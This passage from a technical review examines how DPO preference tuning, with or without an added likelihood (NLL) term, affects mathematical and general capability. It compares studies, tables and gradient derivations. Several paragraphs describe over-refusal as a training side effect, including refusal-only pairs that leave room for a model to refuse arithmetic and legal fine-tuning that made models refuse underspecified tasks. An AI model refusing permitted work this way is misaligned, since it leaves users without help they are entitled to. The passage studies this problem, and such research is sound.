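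Lu and colleagues attribute the drops to noisy labels, since a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, or a wrong answer through one slip in otherwise good reasoning. They argue that this happens more often on MATH, whose problems are harder and more varied. The explanation is plausible but untested. The selected pairs were also weighted differently in the loss, from half to twice the normal weight, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from selection alone.

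The result also complicates the claim that likelihood displacement does the most harm when the two responses in a pair are similar. A near-miss solution shares most of its steps with a correct one, yet training on such pairs improved accuracy. Similarity may do less harm when the few differences between the responses determine which one is correct.

### Where a wrong solution goes wrong

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) changed only the rejected response in each pair. They trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B with SFT on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then used wrong solutions from the SFT model as the rejected responses and the original solutions as the chosen ones.

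Standard pairing uses the whole wrong solution as the rejected response. If a solution has six steps and the mistake is in the fourth, DPO trains the model to make all six steps less likely, including the first three, which are correct, and the last two, which may follow sensibly from the mistake.

Per-step pairing cuts the rejected response off at the mistake. To find the mistake, Setlur and colleagues had the SFT model continue the solution several times from each step and estimated how often it could still reach the right answer. They cut the response at the first step with the lowest estimate. The rejected response keeps its correct early steps, but the mistake makes up more of it because the later steps are removed.

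Standard pairing didn't improve on the SFT model, and results got worse as the number of synthetic problems grew. Tuning beta didn't fully prevent the decline. Per-step pairing improved both GSM8K and MATH scores, about as much as SFT on eight times as many synthetic problems did. Pairing the correct and incorrect solutions whose text differed most worked somewhat better than standard pairing but not as well as per-step pairing.

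The chosen responses and the loss were the same, so the difference must come from the rejected responses. Cutting them puts more emphasis on the mistake, but it also makes them shorter, which leaves less text for DPO to suppress. Either effect could explain the difference. Cutting wrong solutions at random steps would test whether length alone helps.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs

The source of the responses may also affect forgetting. A pair is on-policy if the model being trained wrote both responses, and off-policy if they came from another model, a person or an older dataset. Most DPO runs sample all their responses before training starts, so even on-policy pairs become slightly out of date as the model changes.

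The source of the training answers could affect how much training has to change a model, and so the risk to its other skills. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves a type of problem by method A 40% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and gets the other 50% wrong. Training on its own correct answers could bring it to 80% A and 20% B, so that it is always right and still prefers A. Training on another model's answers, all of which use B, could bring it to 100% B. It would be just as accurate on these problems, but training would have had to change it more.

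Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this idea with reinforcement learning and SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. Among models that reached the same accuracy on the new task, those trained with SFT had lost much more on six other benchmarks, including MMLU and IFEval.

Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. This divergence is the average amount by which training lowered the log-probability of the original model's responses. A curve based on it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. In the image experiment, SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning when it was trained on the correct labels closest to what the network already produced.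 SFT can therefore preserve old skills if its training data requires little change to the model's outputs.

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs and lowers the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by testing four losses, one for each combination. Models trained on their own fresh outputs forgot less, whether or not the loss also lowered the probability of wrong answers. Training on a fixed dataset with SimPO, a preference loss similar to DPO, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concludes from this experiment that lowering the probability of wrong answers had no discernible effect.

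This seems to conflict with Thede and colleagues' finding that DPO forgets much less than SFT. One possible reason is that SimPO has no reference model, while DPO measures every change against one. Another is that Shenfeld and colleagues compared models at equal accuracy on the new task, whereas Thede and colleagues used one fixed training recipe for each method.

*CroCo* includes a more direct test for DPO. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott trained the 9B model EuroLLM on its own responses, then repeated the training with responses written by aya. The table gives the average change over the seven languages, calculated from the paper's results for models trained on all the languages together.

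| Training of EuroLLM-9B | Its own responses | Responses from aya-3B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best response | 0.0 points | −6.8 points |
| DPO on pairs | +0.4 points | +0.2 points |

The source of the responses made a large difference for SFT and almost none for DPO. Off-policy pairs gave DPO smaller gains in most languages but no general loss. The paper concludes that the source of the responses matters rather than their quality, but the experiment can't show this. Aya is a smaller model, and the researchers sampled its responses at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM, so Aya's responses were probably less varied.

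A model can lose capabilities during SFT even when it trains on its own responses. Aya lost 6.1 points after SFT on its own best responses. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found severe forgetting after SFT on outputs sampled once from the starting model, and less after SFT on outputs collected during a reinforcement learning run. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model taught by a version of itself forgot more when it trained on the teacher's outputs than when it trained on its own. How fresh the samples are may therefore matter more than which model produced them. The evidence that fresh samples help is weaker for DPO. In a small test on Danish tasks, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott found no clear gain from sampling new pairs throughout training, but a gain of about 0.6 points from fixed pairs.

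Other DPO results are mixed. Yan and colleagues' Baichuan models improved at mathematics when a Baichuan model wrote both responses, while Hu and colleagues' safety-tuned models kept higher MMLU scores with pairs written by another model. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that training on on-policy pairs produced better answers than training on pairs written by models with 70 billion or more parameters. On one set of prompts, on-policy pairs led to a score of 68.4, compared with 57.2 to 65.9 for pairs from three larger models. The experiment measured answer quality, not forgetting, so it doesn't show that on-policy pairs protect mathematical ability or knowledge.

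### What refusal-only pairs leave unconstrained

Another possible problem with safety and honesty datasets is that they leave out prompts the model should answer. If every chosen response is a refusal, a model that refuses every prompt, including arithmetic problems, gets the same loss as one that refuses only harmful prompts. The reference model doesn't prevent this, because the loss compares it with the trained model only on the responses in the dataset.

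Response length creates a similar gap. Suppose each rejected response is a 200-token set of harmful instructions, and training makes every token in it about 10% less likely, a fall of 0.1 nats per token. The log-probability of the whole response then falls by 20 nats. With beta at 0.1, that gives a margin of 2 and cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.13, even if the refusal becomes no more likely. Training could therefore lower the loss by making long, structured answers in general slightly less likely, including worked solutions in mathematics.

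Abstention pairs have the same weakness unless, in some of them, the preferred response is a correct answer and the rejected one is a needless refusal. Song and colleagues included such pairs, but even those don't test whether the model can do long division.

A skill that the training pairs don't constrain doesn't necessarily get worse. Qwen's MMLU score, for example, stayed steady after training on Sun, Zhang and colleagues' refusal pairs. The loss permits changes in whatever the pairs leave out, and the model's existing weights and the size of the update affect which of those changes happen.

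Similarly, training data on other subjects doesn't constrain when a model refuses. Thede and colleagues found that after DPO on legal preferences, the Llama models' scores for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1%. After SFT on legal data, the Gemma models' scores for attempting tasks with missing details fell by 54.9% because the models increasingly refused, even though safety wasn't the purpose of the training.

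### What each comparison isolates

None of these experiments changed only one thing, but their weaknesses differ.

| Comparison | Intended difference | Kept the same | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thede and colleagues, controlled runs | SFT or DPO | Amount and mix of data, learning rate, batch size | Response style and length; a possible NLL term in DPO |
| Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, first test | SFT or DPO | Prompts and chosen responses | Learning rate 40 times higher for SFT |
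| Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, second test | Who wrote the responses | Prompts, loss and settings within each method | Quality and variety of the responses |
| Lu and colleagues | Random or selected pairs | Starting model, steps, batch size, learning rate | Weights on the pairs |
| Setlur and colleagues | Whole or shortened rejected response | Chosen responses, loss, starting model | Length of the rejected response |
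| Shenfeld and colleagues | Fixed data or the model's own fresh outputs | Prompts; accuracy on the new task when comparing | No reference model in SimPO |

The number of training steps probably doesn't explain why capability fell more after SFT than after DPO in Thede and colleagues' main runs, since DPO saw more than twice as many examples. The learning rate is harder to rule out. Even at the same learning rate, two loss functions can change a model by different amounts, so the fairest comparison is between models that have learned the new behaviour equally well.

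For safety tuning, a developer could train copies of one instruct model on the same harmful prompts with SFT and with DPO, each on the model's own responses and on another model's. Each combination would need several learning rates, and the responses from the two sources would need similar lengths. Comparing GSM8K and MMLU scores only between models that refuse the same share of harmful requests and the same small share of harmless ones would show how much of the capability loss comes from the training method and how much from the source of the responses.

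## Adding a likelihood term on the chosen response

To stop the chosen response from becoming less likely during DPO, developers most often add a second loss, the response's negative log-likelihood (NLL), which falls as the response becomes more likely. SFT uses the same loss. Adding it requires no extra data, since every preference pair already contains a chosen response. Meta and NVIDIA have used it in large models. The strongest evidence for it comes from preference pairs about mathematics, so it is less clear how well it protects mathematical skill when the pairs teach safety or honesty.

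### The combined loss and its gradient

For one preference pair with margin *m*, the combined loss is

$$\ell = -\log\sigma(m)\;-\;\alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here |*y*<sub>w</sub>| is the number of tokens in the chosen response, and α sets the weight of the NLL term. Dividing by this length averages the loss over tokens, so long responses don't dominate the term.

The likelihood term separates training runs that have the same DPO loss, such as Runs A and B in the earlier example. Suppose alpha is 1 and the chosen response has 100 tokens and a starting log-probability of −22. The term then adds 0.42 to the loss of Run A, where the chosen response lost 20 nats, and 0.12 to the loss of Run B, where it gained 10. This gives Run B a much lower total loss. Run B also suppresses the rejected response only half as much as Run A, which could matter for other skills.

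The gradient of the combined loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\Big(\beta\,\sigma(-m)+\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;+\;\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

Each gradient's coefficient determines how strongly a training step pushes on that response's log-probability. DPO's coefficient, βσ(−*m*), shrinks as the margin *m* grows, while the NLL term adds a constant α/|*y*<sub>w</sub>| to the upward push on the chosen response.

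With beta at 0.1, alpha at 1 and a chosen response of 200 tokens, the NLL push is 1/200, or 0.005. DPO's push starts at 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, ten times as strong. The two are equal when σ(−*m*) is 0.05, at a margin of about 2.9, and the NLL push is larger at margins above that.

The NLL term matters because lowering the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the chosen one. Let *g*<sub>w</sub> and *g*<sub>l</sub> be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. After a small gradient step on one pair, the chosen response becomes less likely if *g*<sub>w</sub>·*g*<sub>l</sub> is larger than *g*<sub>w</sub>·*g*<sub>w</sub> multiplied by a factor. This factor is always 1 for DPO alone, and the NLL term raises it to 1 + α/(|*y*<sub>w</sub>|βσ(−*m*)).

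| Margin | DPO push | NLL push | Threshold with the NLL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 1.4 |
| 2.9 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 3.8 |

At these settings, the term hardly changes the first steps, but it makes a continued fall in the chosen response's probability much less likely once the model separates the two responses well. Real training steps combine many pairs, so the thresholds are only a rough guide.

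The NLL push is stronger on short responses. For a refusal of 20 tokens it is 0.05, as strong as DPO's at the start, so on safety data the term can matter from the first step. However, it pushes towards refusals, which could directly raise or lower the likelihood of a correct mathematics solution, depending on how the gradients of the solution and the refusal overlap.

The term could also help indirectly. Raising the chosen response's probability widens the margin sooner, which weakens DPO's pressure to lower the rejected response's probability. If suppressing long, structured rejected responses damages mathematical reasoning, this should reduce the damage. A larger alpha would strengthen this effect, but *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that a weight large enough to correct DPO's weaknesses fully also makes the NLL term dominate training.

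### A test on mathematics pairs

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with and without the term on Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat. The model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. Solutions with the right final answer were used as chosen responses, and those with a wrong answer as rejected ones. GSM8K's human-written solutions also counted as chosen, so every problem had at least one chosen response. Ten pairs per problem gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs after filtering.

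The researchers tried values of alpha from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1, with beta at 0.1. They ran similar experiments on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. The table shows accuracy after one round of training.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
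| DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 10.5% | 83.5% |
| DPO with the NLL term | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |

Adding the likelihood term to DPO, with the same preference pairs, raised GSM8K accuracy by 11.3 points, which is about six standard errors even if the two scores are independent. The combination also beat SFT on the chosen responses alone by 7.9 points, so both the comparison with wrong solutions and the supervised term seem to have helped.

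The other two tests support the term less clearly. On MATH, adding it to DPO raised the score by 5.3 points, but the result was only 0.9 points above SFT alone, a difference that chance could explain. On ARC-Challenge, DPO without the term achieved most of the gain, and the term added the remaining 2 points, or 1.3 standard errors. The paper also doesn't report tuning beta separately for plain DPO, which might have narrowed the gaps.

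Pang and colleagues then repeated the procedure, using each new model to generate the next set of pairs and as the next reference model. GSM8K accuracy rose to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over three further rounds, and MATH accuracy rose to 19.9% and 20.8% over two. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8% on GSM8K, so most of the later gain came from updating the model between rounds.

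### Why SFT before DPO was no substitute

SFT on the chosen responses before DPO did not have the same effect as adding the NLL term, even though that term is an SFT loss. Starting from the SFT checkpoint, plain DPO lowered accuracy by 4.9 points on GSM8K and 6.3 on MATH. The drop on MATH is larger than any well-supported drop on MMLU in the safety studies, even though these preference pairs were about mathematics.

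Part of the reason is that SFT on the chosen solutions also raised the probability of the rejected ones. Pang and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of the rejected solutions rose almost as much as those of the chosen ones. The same model had written nearly all the solutions, so right and wrong ones probably shared most of their style and many of their steps.

DPO then takes the SFT model as its reference and starts from a margin of zero. Nothing in its loss preserves the probability that the chosen solutions gained during SFT. That probability may even be more likely to fall, because DPO's gradient is smaller on tokens that SFT has already made likely. Consistent with this, the chosen solutions lost more probability during DPO on GSM8K when training started from the SFT model. An NLL term in the DPO loss trains the model on the chosen solutions at every step. With this term, the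 chosen solutions gained probability and GSM8K accuracy reached 73.1% from either starting point.

A fall in the probability of the chosen responses doesn't explain every result, though. In the MATH runs, the log-probabilities of the chosen solutions rose slightly during plain DPO, but accuracy was 12.4%, compared with 12.5% for the original model. The NLL term may have helped there simply because it trained the model on correct solutions.

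The main difficulty in applying these results to safety tuning is that the chosen responses here were correct mathematics solutions, so the term directly taught the skill that the benchmark measures. On safety pairs, it would teach refusals. The failed safety run by Razin and colleagues shows that a supervised term can keep a model from losing its refusals, but they didn't measure mathematics performance.

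Pang and colleagues consider it unclear whether the likelihood term is needed when the responses come from other models. In their experiments, nearly all the responses came from the model being trained, which already gave them a fairly high probability.

### A theoretical argument for the term

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same kind of loss from a different problem. Preference data gives little information about responses unlike those in the pairs. A reward inferred from the data can therefore be far too high for some of these responses, and a model trained to maximise that reward may become more likely to produce them.

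The simplest example has three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference model assigns probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. In the only training pair, A is preferred to B. C is the worst response but never appears in the data. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever B has a probability of zero and A doesn't, so a model that produces A and C with 50% probability each has the same loss as one that always produces A. Adding −log π(A) to the loss makes always producing A the only optimum.

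For the general case, they imagine an adversary who chooses the reward function *r* after seeing the model π. The model should do as well as possible against the worst choice:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\,\Big\{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,a)-r(x,a_0)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal D}(r)\Big\}$$

The response *a* comes from the model, and *a*<sub>0</sub> comes from a baseline such as the chosen responses in the data. The loss ℒ<sub>𝒟</sub>(*r*) is large when the reward contradicts the recorded preferences, and λ (η in the paper) balances the two parts. The adversary chooses a reward that makes the model score poorly relative to the baseline, but is penalized for contradicting the data. This leaves it little freedom where data is plentiful, but it can assign a very low reward where there is almost none, so the model does best to avoid responses that the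 data doesn't cover.

Training a language model against an explicit adversary would be difficult, but the problem reduces to an ordinary loss in three steps:

1. Swap the maximum and the minimum. This is valid under certain conditions on the set of possible reward functions, roughly that it is compact and that mixtures of rewards behave well.
2. For a fixed reward, solve for the best model. The answer is the formula behind DPO, where dividing by a constant *Z* for each prompt makes the probabilities sum to one. The value of this solution is β log *Z*.
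3. Use that formula to write the reward in terms of the model. The *Z* terms cancel, and the reward of the baseline response leaves −β log π(*a*<sub>0</sub> | *x*), plus a part that training can't change.

The result is

$$\min_{\pi}\,\Big\{\lambda\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(a_0\mid x)\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)\Big\}$$

If the baseline consists of the chosen responses, the first part is an NLL term weighted by λβ and not divided by length. This is why Liu and colleagues call the SFT loss an implicit adversarial regulariser. They also point out that the added term changes the direction of DPO's gradient on a pair, while changing β only rescales it.

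The argument comes with a guarantee that limits how far the trained model's true human reward can fall below that of any other model, such as an ideal one. With *N* preference pairs, the shortfall is at most proportional to 1/√*N*, so four times as much data halves the bound. The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is bounded and belongs to the set the adversary can choose from.

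The bound also requires the data to cover the comparison model's responses. Liu and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, which is large if some reward function could fit the pairs well and still be badly wrong about those responses. The coefficient is squared in the bound. The data can leave out bad responses as long as it covers good ones.

The condition on prompts matters most for capability loss. The guarantee extends to new prompts only if the training prompts cover them, meaning that no kind of prompt is vastly more common in the new set than in the training set. A safety dataset without arithmetic doesn't cover GSM8K, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its mathematical ability after safety tuning. The theorem also describes the exact optimum of the loss, which a short training run on a neural network may not reach.

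### The experiments behind the theory

Liu and colleagues tested their loss, Regularized Preference Optimization, on two SFT models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Google's Gemma. They trained both on general preference pairs, with λ at 0.005. After training, the chosen responses had clearly higher log-probabilities than under plain DPO.

The gains in chat quality were small. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers over plain DPO's in 56% of comparisons for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. With 150 prompts each, the margin of error is about 8 points, so neither result rules out a tie. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates replies in short conversations from 1 to 10, Mistral's score rose from 7.28 to 7.38 and Gemma's from 7.69 to 7.92.

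Another experiment on the Gemma model is more relevant to capability loss. It used the likelihood term divided by length, with a weight of 0.2 and beta set to 0.5. ARC consists of science questions, and MBPP consists of short Python programming problems.

| Test | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO with the NLL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.4% | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| ARC-Easy | 75.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
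| ARC-Challenge | 45.8% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| MBPP | 50.3% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| MBPP Plus | 44.2% | 43.9% | 46.3% |

The 4.6-point difference on GSM8K is 2.4 standard errors if the scores are independent, so the term probably helped in this run. But plain DPO had not measurably lowered the model's scores on any of these tests, so the term added skill here rather than preventing a loss. The pairs also came from a broad mixture of public datasets, and raising the probability of good general answers could plausibly improve arithmetic in a way that raising the probability of refusals would not.

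### Llama 3 and later recipes

Meta used the NLL term in 2024 to train its Llama 3 models, which went through six rounds of SFT and DPO. It set beta to 0.1 and the weight of the term to 0.2. Meta added the term to keep the log-probability of the chosen responses from falling and to preserve the desired format of the model's output.

Meta also left formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, out of the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both responses of a pair, so DPO pushes their probability up in one and down in the other. Meta found that models trained with these tokens in the loss sometimes repeated the end of a response or stopped abruptly, and suspected that this conflict was the cause. Such faults could easily lower a GSM8K score even if the model's arithmetic had not gotten worse.

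Meta describes its term as similar to that of Pang and colleagues, which suggests that Meta also divides by response length. If so, the NLL push for a response of 284 tokens, the average in Meta's preference data, would be 0.0007, about a seventieth of DPO's push at the start of training. Meta's use of the term in Llama 3 shows that the company found it worthwhile, but Meta gives no scores for a run without it, so how much capability it saved is unknown.

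The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), on a family of Chinese language models, adopts the same beta and weight and also leaves out the tokens that end a response. It calls the term crucial for performance, citing Pang and colleagues.

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to judge other models' answers. In each pair, the chosen response argued for the correct verdict and the rejected one for an incorrect verdict. The developers tried weights of 0.5 and 1 for the likelihood term and chose 1. The model's average score across three types of judging task rose from 0.660 to 0.756. On one of the eleven benchmarks, which involves choosing the better of two long answers, the score fell from 0.730 to 0.688. The term therefore didn't prevent every loss, even in judging, the skill the pairs taught. The paper includes no tests of general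 knowledge or mathematics.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a much smaller weight worked best for chat. It used DPO with the term as a baseline and tried five weights from 0.01 to 0.5. A weight of 0.03 scored highest on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. That weight could still be too small to protect mathematical ability, since AlpacaEval mostly rewards helpful answers.

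### Nemotron-4 and the trade-off between chat and knowledge

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes the problem in a much larger model of 340 billion parameters. During DPO, the chosen and rejected responses both became steadily less likely while the gap between them widened, even when the chosen responses were good. With long enough training, a gain on one benchmark usually came with a loss on another, such as a higher MT-Bench score and a lower MMLU score. The report gives no figures for these runs.

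NVIDIA responded by adding an SFT loss on the chosen responses to keep the model from moving far from the preference data. Several intermediate models had written the responses, so most pairs were off-policy, the case that Pang and colleagues had left open. Because the SFT loss also trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, NVIDIA used a reward model to keep only pairs whose chosen response was good, except where answers could be checked directly. It then trained the model for one epoch on the remaining 160,000 pairs.

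NVIDIA searched learning rates from 3×10⁻⁸ to 3×10⁻⁷, values of beta from 0.0003 to 0.003, and SFT weights from 0.00001 to 0.001. The report does not give the final values.

After DPO came three rounds of a method that NVIDIA calls Reward-aware Preference Optimization. DPO only uses the order of two responses, so it keeps pushing them apart even if the rejected one is nearly as good. NVIDIA's method instead sets a target for the margin, the difference between the scores *r*<sub>w</sub> and *r*<sub>l</sub> that a reward model gives the two responses:

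$$\ell=\sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(m)}+\big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(m)},\qquad b=r_w-r_l$$

The loss is zero when the margin *m* equals the target *b* and rises on either side. If the scores differ by 1, a margin of 0 gives a loss of 0.11 and a margin of 4 gives 0.51. Plain DPO would give a much lower loss at a margin of 4 than at 0. NVIDIA used 300,000 pairs for this stage and kept the SFT term at its smallest weight, 0.00001.

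The table shows scores after each stage. MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval are percentages, as is IFEval, for which the table gives the strict score.

| Test | Code SFT | General SFT | DPO with SFT term | Reward-aware, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | 72.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
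| HumanEval | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

DPO with the SFT term changed the scores very little. MMLU rose by 0.1 points, GSM8K by 0.6 and HumanEval by one problem, while MT-Bench fell slightly. NVIDIA therefore avoided the drop in MMLU it had seen earlier, but did not get the accompanying gain on MT-Bench.

The term may not have caused these results. NVIDIA also filtered the pairs, used low learning rates and included prompts from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, and it reports no scores for the same run without the term. The large gains came in the reward-aware stage, where the SFT weight was lowest. That stage had more data and a new loss, so its gains don't show how much the term contributed either.

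### Why the weights are not comparable

The recipes above use weights (α) from 0.00001 to 1, but a smaller weight doesn't always mean a weaker term, because the term's strength relative to DPO also depends on β and on whether the developers divide the NLL by the response's length. At the start of training, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the chosen response's log-probability has magnitude β/2. The NLL term's gradient is 2α/β times as large without length division and 2α/(β|*y*<sub>w</sub>|) times as large with it. For a 200-token response, dividing makes the term 200 times weaker.

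Beta also determines how quickly DPO's push fades as the chosen response gains on the rejected one. With beta at 0.001, the chosen response has to gain 2,000 nats for a margin of 2. The last column of the table gives the gain at which the NLL push exceeds DPO's. All rows assume a chosen response of 200 tokens. NVIDIA doesn't state its final settings or whether it divided by length, so its two rows use values from the middle of the ranges it reports.

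| Recipe | Beta | Weight | Divided by length | NLL push relative to DPO's at the start | Gain at which NLL push is larger (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, GSM8K | 0.1 | 1 | Yes | 10% | 29 |
| Llama 3 and TeleChat2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Probably | 2% | 46 |
| Liu and colleagues, Mistral chat model | 0.01 | 0.00005 | No | 1% | 530 |
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma mathematics test | 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.4% | 12 |
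| NVIDIA, if undivided | 0.001 | 0.0001 | No | 20% | 2,200 |
| NVIDIA, if divided | 0.001 | 0.0001 | Yes | 0.1% | 7,600 |

Llama 3 and Liu and colleagues' mathematics test both use a weight of 0.2. In the mathematics test, the likelihood term starts five times weaker relative to DPO but overtakes it much sooner because beta is higher. NVIDIA's weight of 0.0001 would make the term weaker at the start than in any other row if NVIDIA divided it by response length, and stronger than in any other row if it didn't. Dividing by length would leave the term with almost no effect, so NVIDIA probably didn't do so.

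Even a written formula may not show whether the NLL was divided by response length. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* gives a loss without this division, but also reports that at a weight of 0.5, the two parts of the loss were about equal when training began. DPO's loss starts at 0.69, so the unweighted NLL must have been about 1.4. Without division, a 200-token response would need an average token probability of about 99% for an NLL that low. With division, the average would be about 25%, which is much more plausible, so the researchers' code probably did divide by length.

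The paper treats that point of equal size as the limit beyond which the supervised loss would dominate. However, training depends on the slopes of the two losses, not their sizes. If the NLL loss is divided by response length, then with an alpha of 0.5, a beta of 0.1 and a 200-token response, its slope is 0.0025, a twentieth of DPO's at the start of training. A developer reproducing a recipe therefore needs its beta, typical response length and code as well as its alpha.

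### Three methods called RPO

Three of the methods in this section share the abbreviation RPO, and all three appeared in 2024.

| Full name | Source | Main change to DPO | Role of the NLL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization | Pang and colleagues | New pairs from the latest model in each round | Weight alpha, divided by length |
| Regularized Preference Optimization | Liu and colleagues | The added term itself | Weight λβ, undivided in the theory |
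| Reward-aware Preference Optimization | NVIDIA | A target for the margin, set by a reward model | A small extra, at 0.00001 |

The first two methods give nearly the same loss for a single round of training, apart from the weight and the division by length. NVIDIA's method differs more, since its main loss would limit the margin even without the NLL term. The "RPO α" setting in *Atla Selene Mini* refers to the first method, since the paper credits its loss to Pang and colleagues.

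## Limits of the likelihood term and losses designed to replace it

The NLL term directly raises the probability of only the chosen responses. In safety data, these are mostly refusals, and neither the DPO term nor the NLL term is computed on mathematics prompts.

### Refusals as chosen responses

The term can still affect mathematics indirectly. With the term added, the earlier formula for how one small step on a safety pair changes the log-probability of a correct mathematics solution becomes

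$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\Big[\Big(\beta\,\sigma(-m)+\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\Big)\,g'\cdot g_w-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,g'\cdot g_l\Big]$$

As before, η is the learning rate, and *g′*, *g*<sub>w</sub> and *g*<sub>l</sub> are the gradients for the solution, the refusal and the unsafe reply. The NLL term adds α/|*y*<sub>w</sub>| to the first product but doesn't change the second, which is the effect of suppressing the unsafe reply.

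The table gives an example with invented overlaps. The solution resembles the unsafe instructions, so *g′*·*g*<sub>l</sub> is 3. Beta is 0.1, alpha is 1, the refusal has 20 tokens and the margin is 0. With these values, DPO and the NLL term each push on the refusal with a weight of 0.05.

| Overlap of solution and refusal (*g′*·*g*<sub>w</sub>) | Change under DPO (× η) | Change with the NLL term (× η) |
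|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| −1 | −0.20 | −0.25 |

The term helps in the first row and does harm in the last. In every row, the 0.15 lost by suppressing the instructions remains.

The likelihood term can indirectly reduce how much training must lower the unsafe reply's probability, because raising the refusal's probability widens the margin. This benefit is small when refusals are short. If each token of a 20-token refusal starts with a probability of 0.8, the refusal's log-probability is about −4.5 and can rise by at most 4.5 nats. At a beta of 0.1, that adds at most 0.45 to the margin. To reach a margin of 2, training must still lower the unsafe reply's log-probability by at least 15.5 nats, compared with 20 if the refusal gains nothing.

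All of this is inferred from the loss, not shown by experiment. Testing it would require training on the same refusal pairs with and without the term, and running a mathematics benchmark before and after each run. Razin and colleagues did the training runs without measuring mathematics performance.

In honesty data, some chosen responses may be correct answers and others admissions of ignorance. The likelihood term reinforces both, so its effect depends on the mix of pairs.

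### A weight that never fades

DPO's gradient shrinks during training while the weight of the NLL term stays fixed, so the NLL term can come to dominate. *Rethinking DPO* calculates that with beta at 0.1 and alpha at 1, the NLL term's gradient on the chosen response is at least ten times as large as DPO's. This assumes the NLL isn't divided by response length.

Although the likelihood term has a constant weight, its gradient on a token's logit shrinks as the token becomes more likely, from 0.2 at a probability of 80% to 0.01 at 99%. The likelihood term therefore fades only once the model has nearly memorised the chosen response, whereas the DPO term fades once the model separates the chosen and rejected responses well, whether or not it is likely to generate either one.

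To see where each loss leads, the researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over about 640 pairs, 1% of the general preference dataset UltraFeedback. Plain DPO made both the chosen and rejected responses less likely. With the NLL term at an alpha of 1, the probability of the chosen responses approached 100% and that of the rejected ones approached zero. When asked to solve *x*² + 3 = 12, the DPO model repeated one equation over and over, and the model trained with the NLL term produced a long string of meaningless fractions.

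The paper's measurements don't clearly support its view that this is a fault of the term. The average KL divergence from the reference model was 372 after plain DPO and 347 with the term, so the term slightly reduced the drift. The run is better evidence that the term fails to prevent damage from extreme overtraining than that it causes the damage. Similar damage is unlikely in training that makes one to three passes over the data.

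### Copying poor or unfamiliar responses

DPO requires only that the chosen response be better than the rejected one, so a mediocre answer paired with a terrible one is still useful training data. The NLL term, however, trains the model to write the mediocre answer, which is why NVIDIA filtered its pairs for quality.

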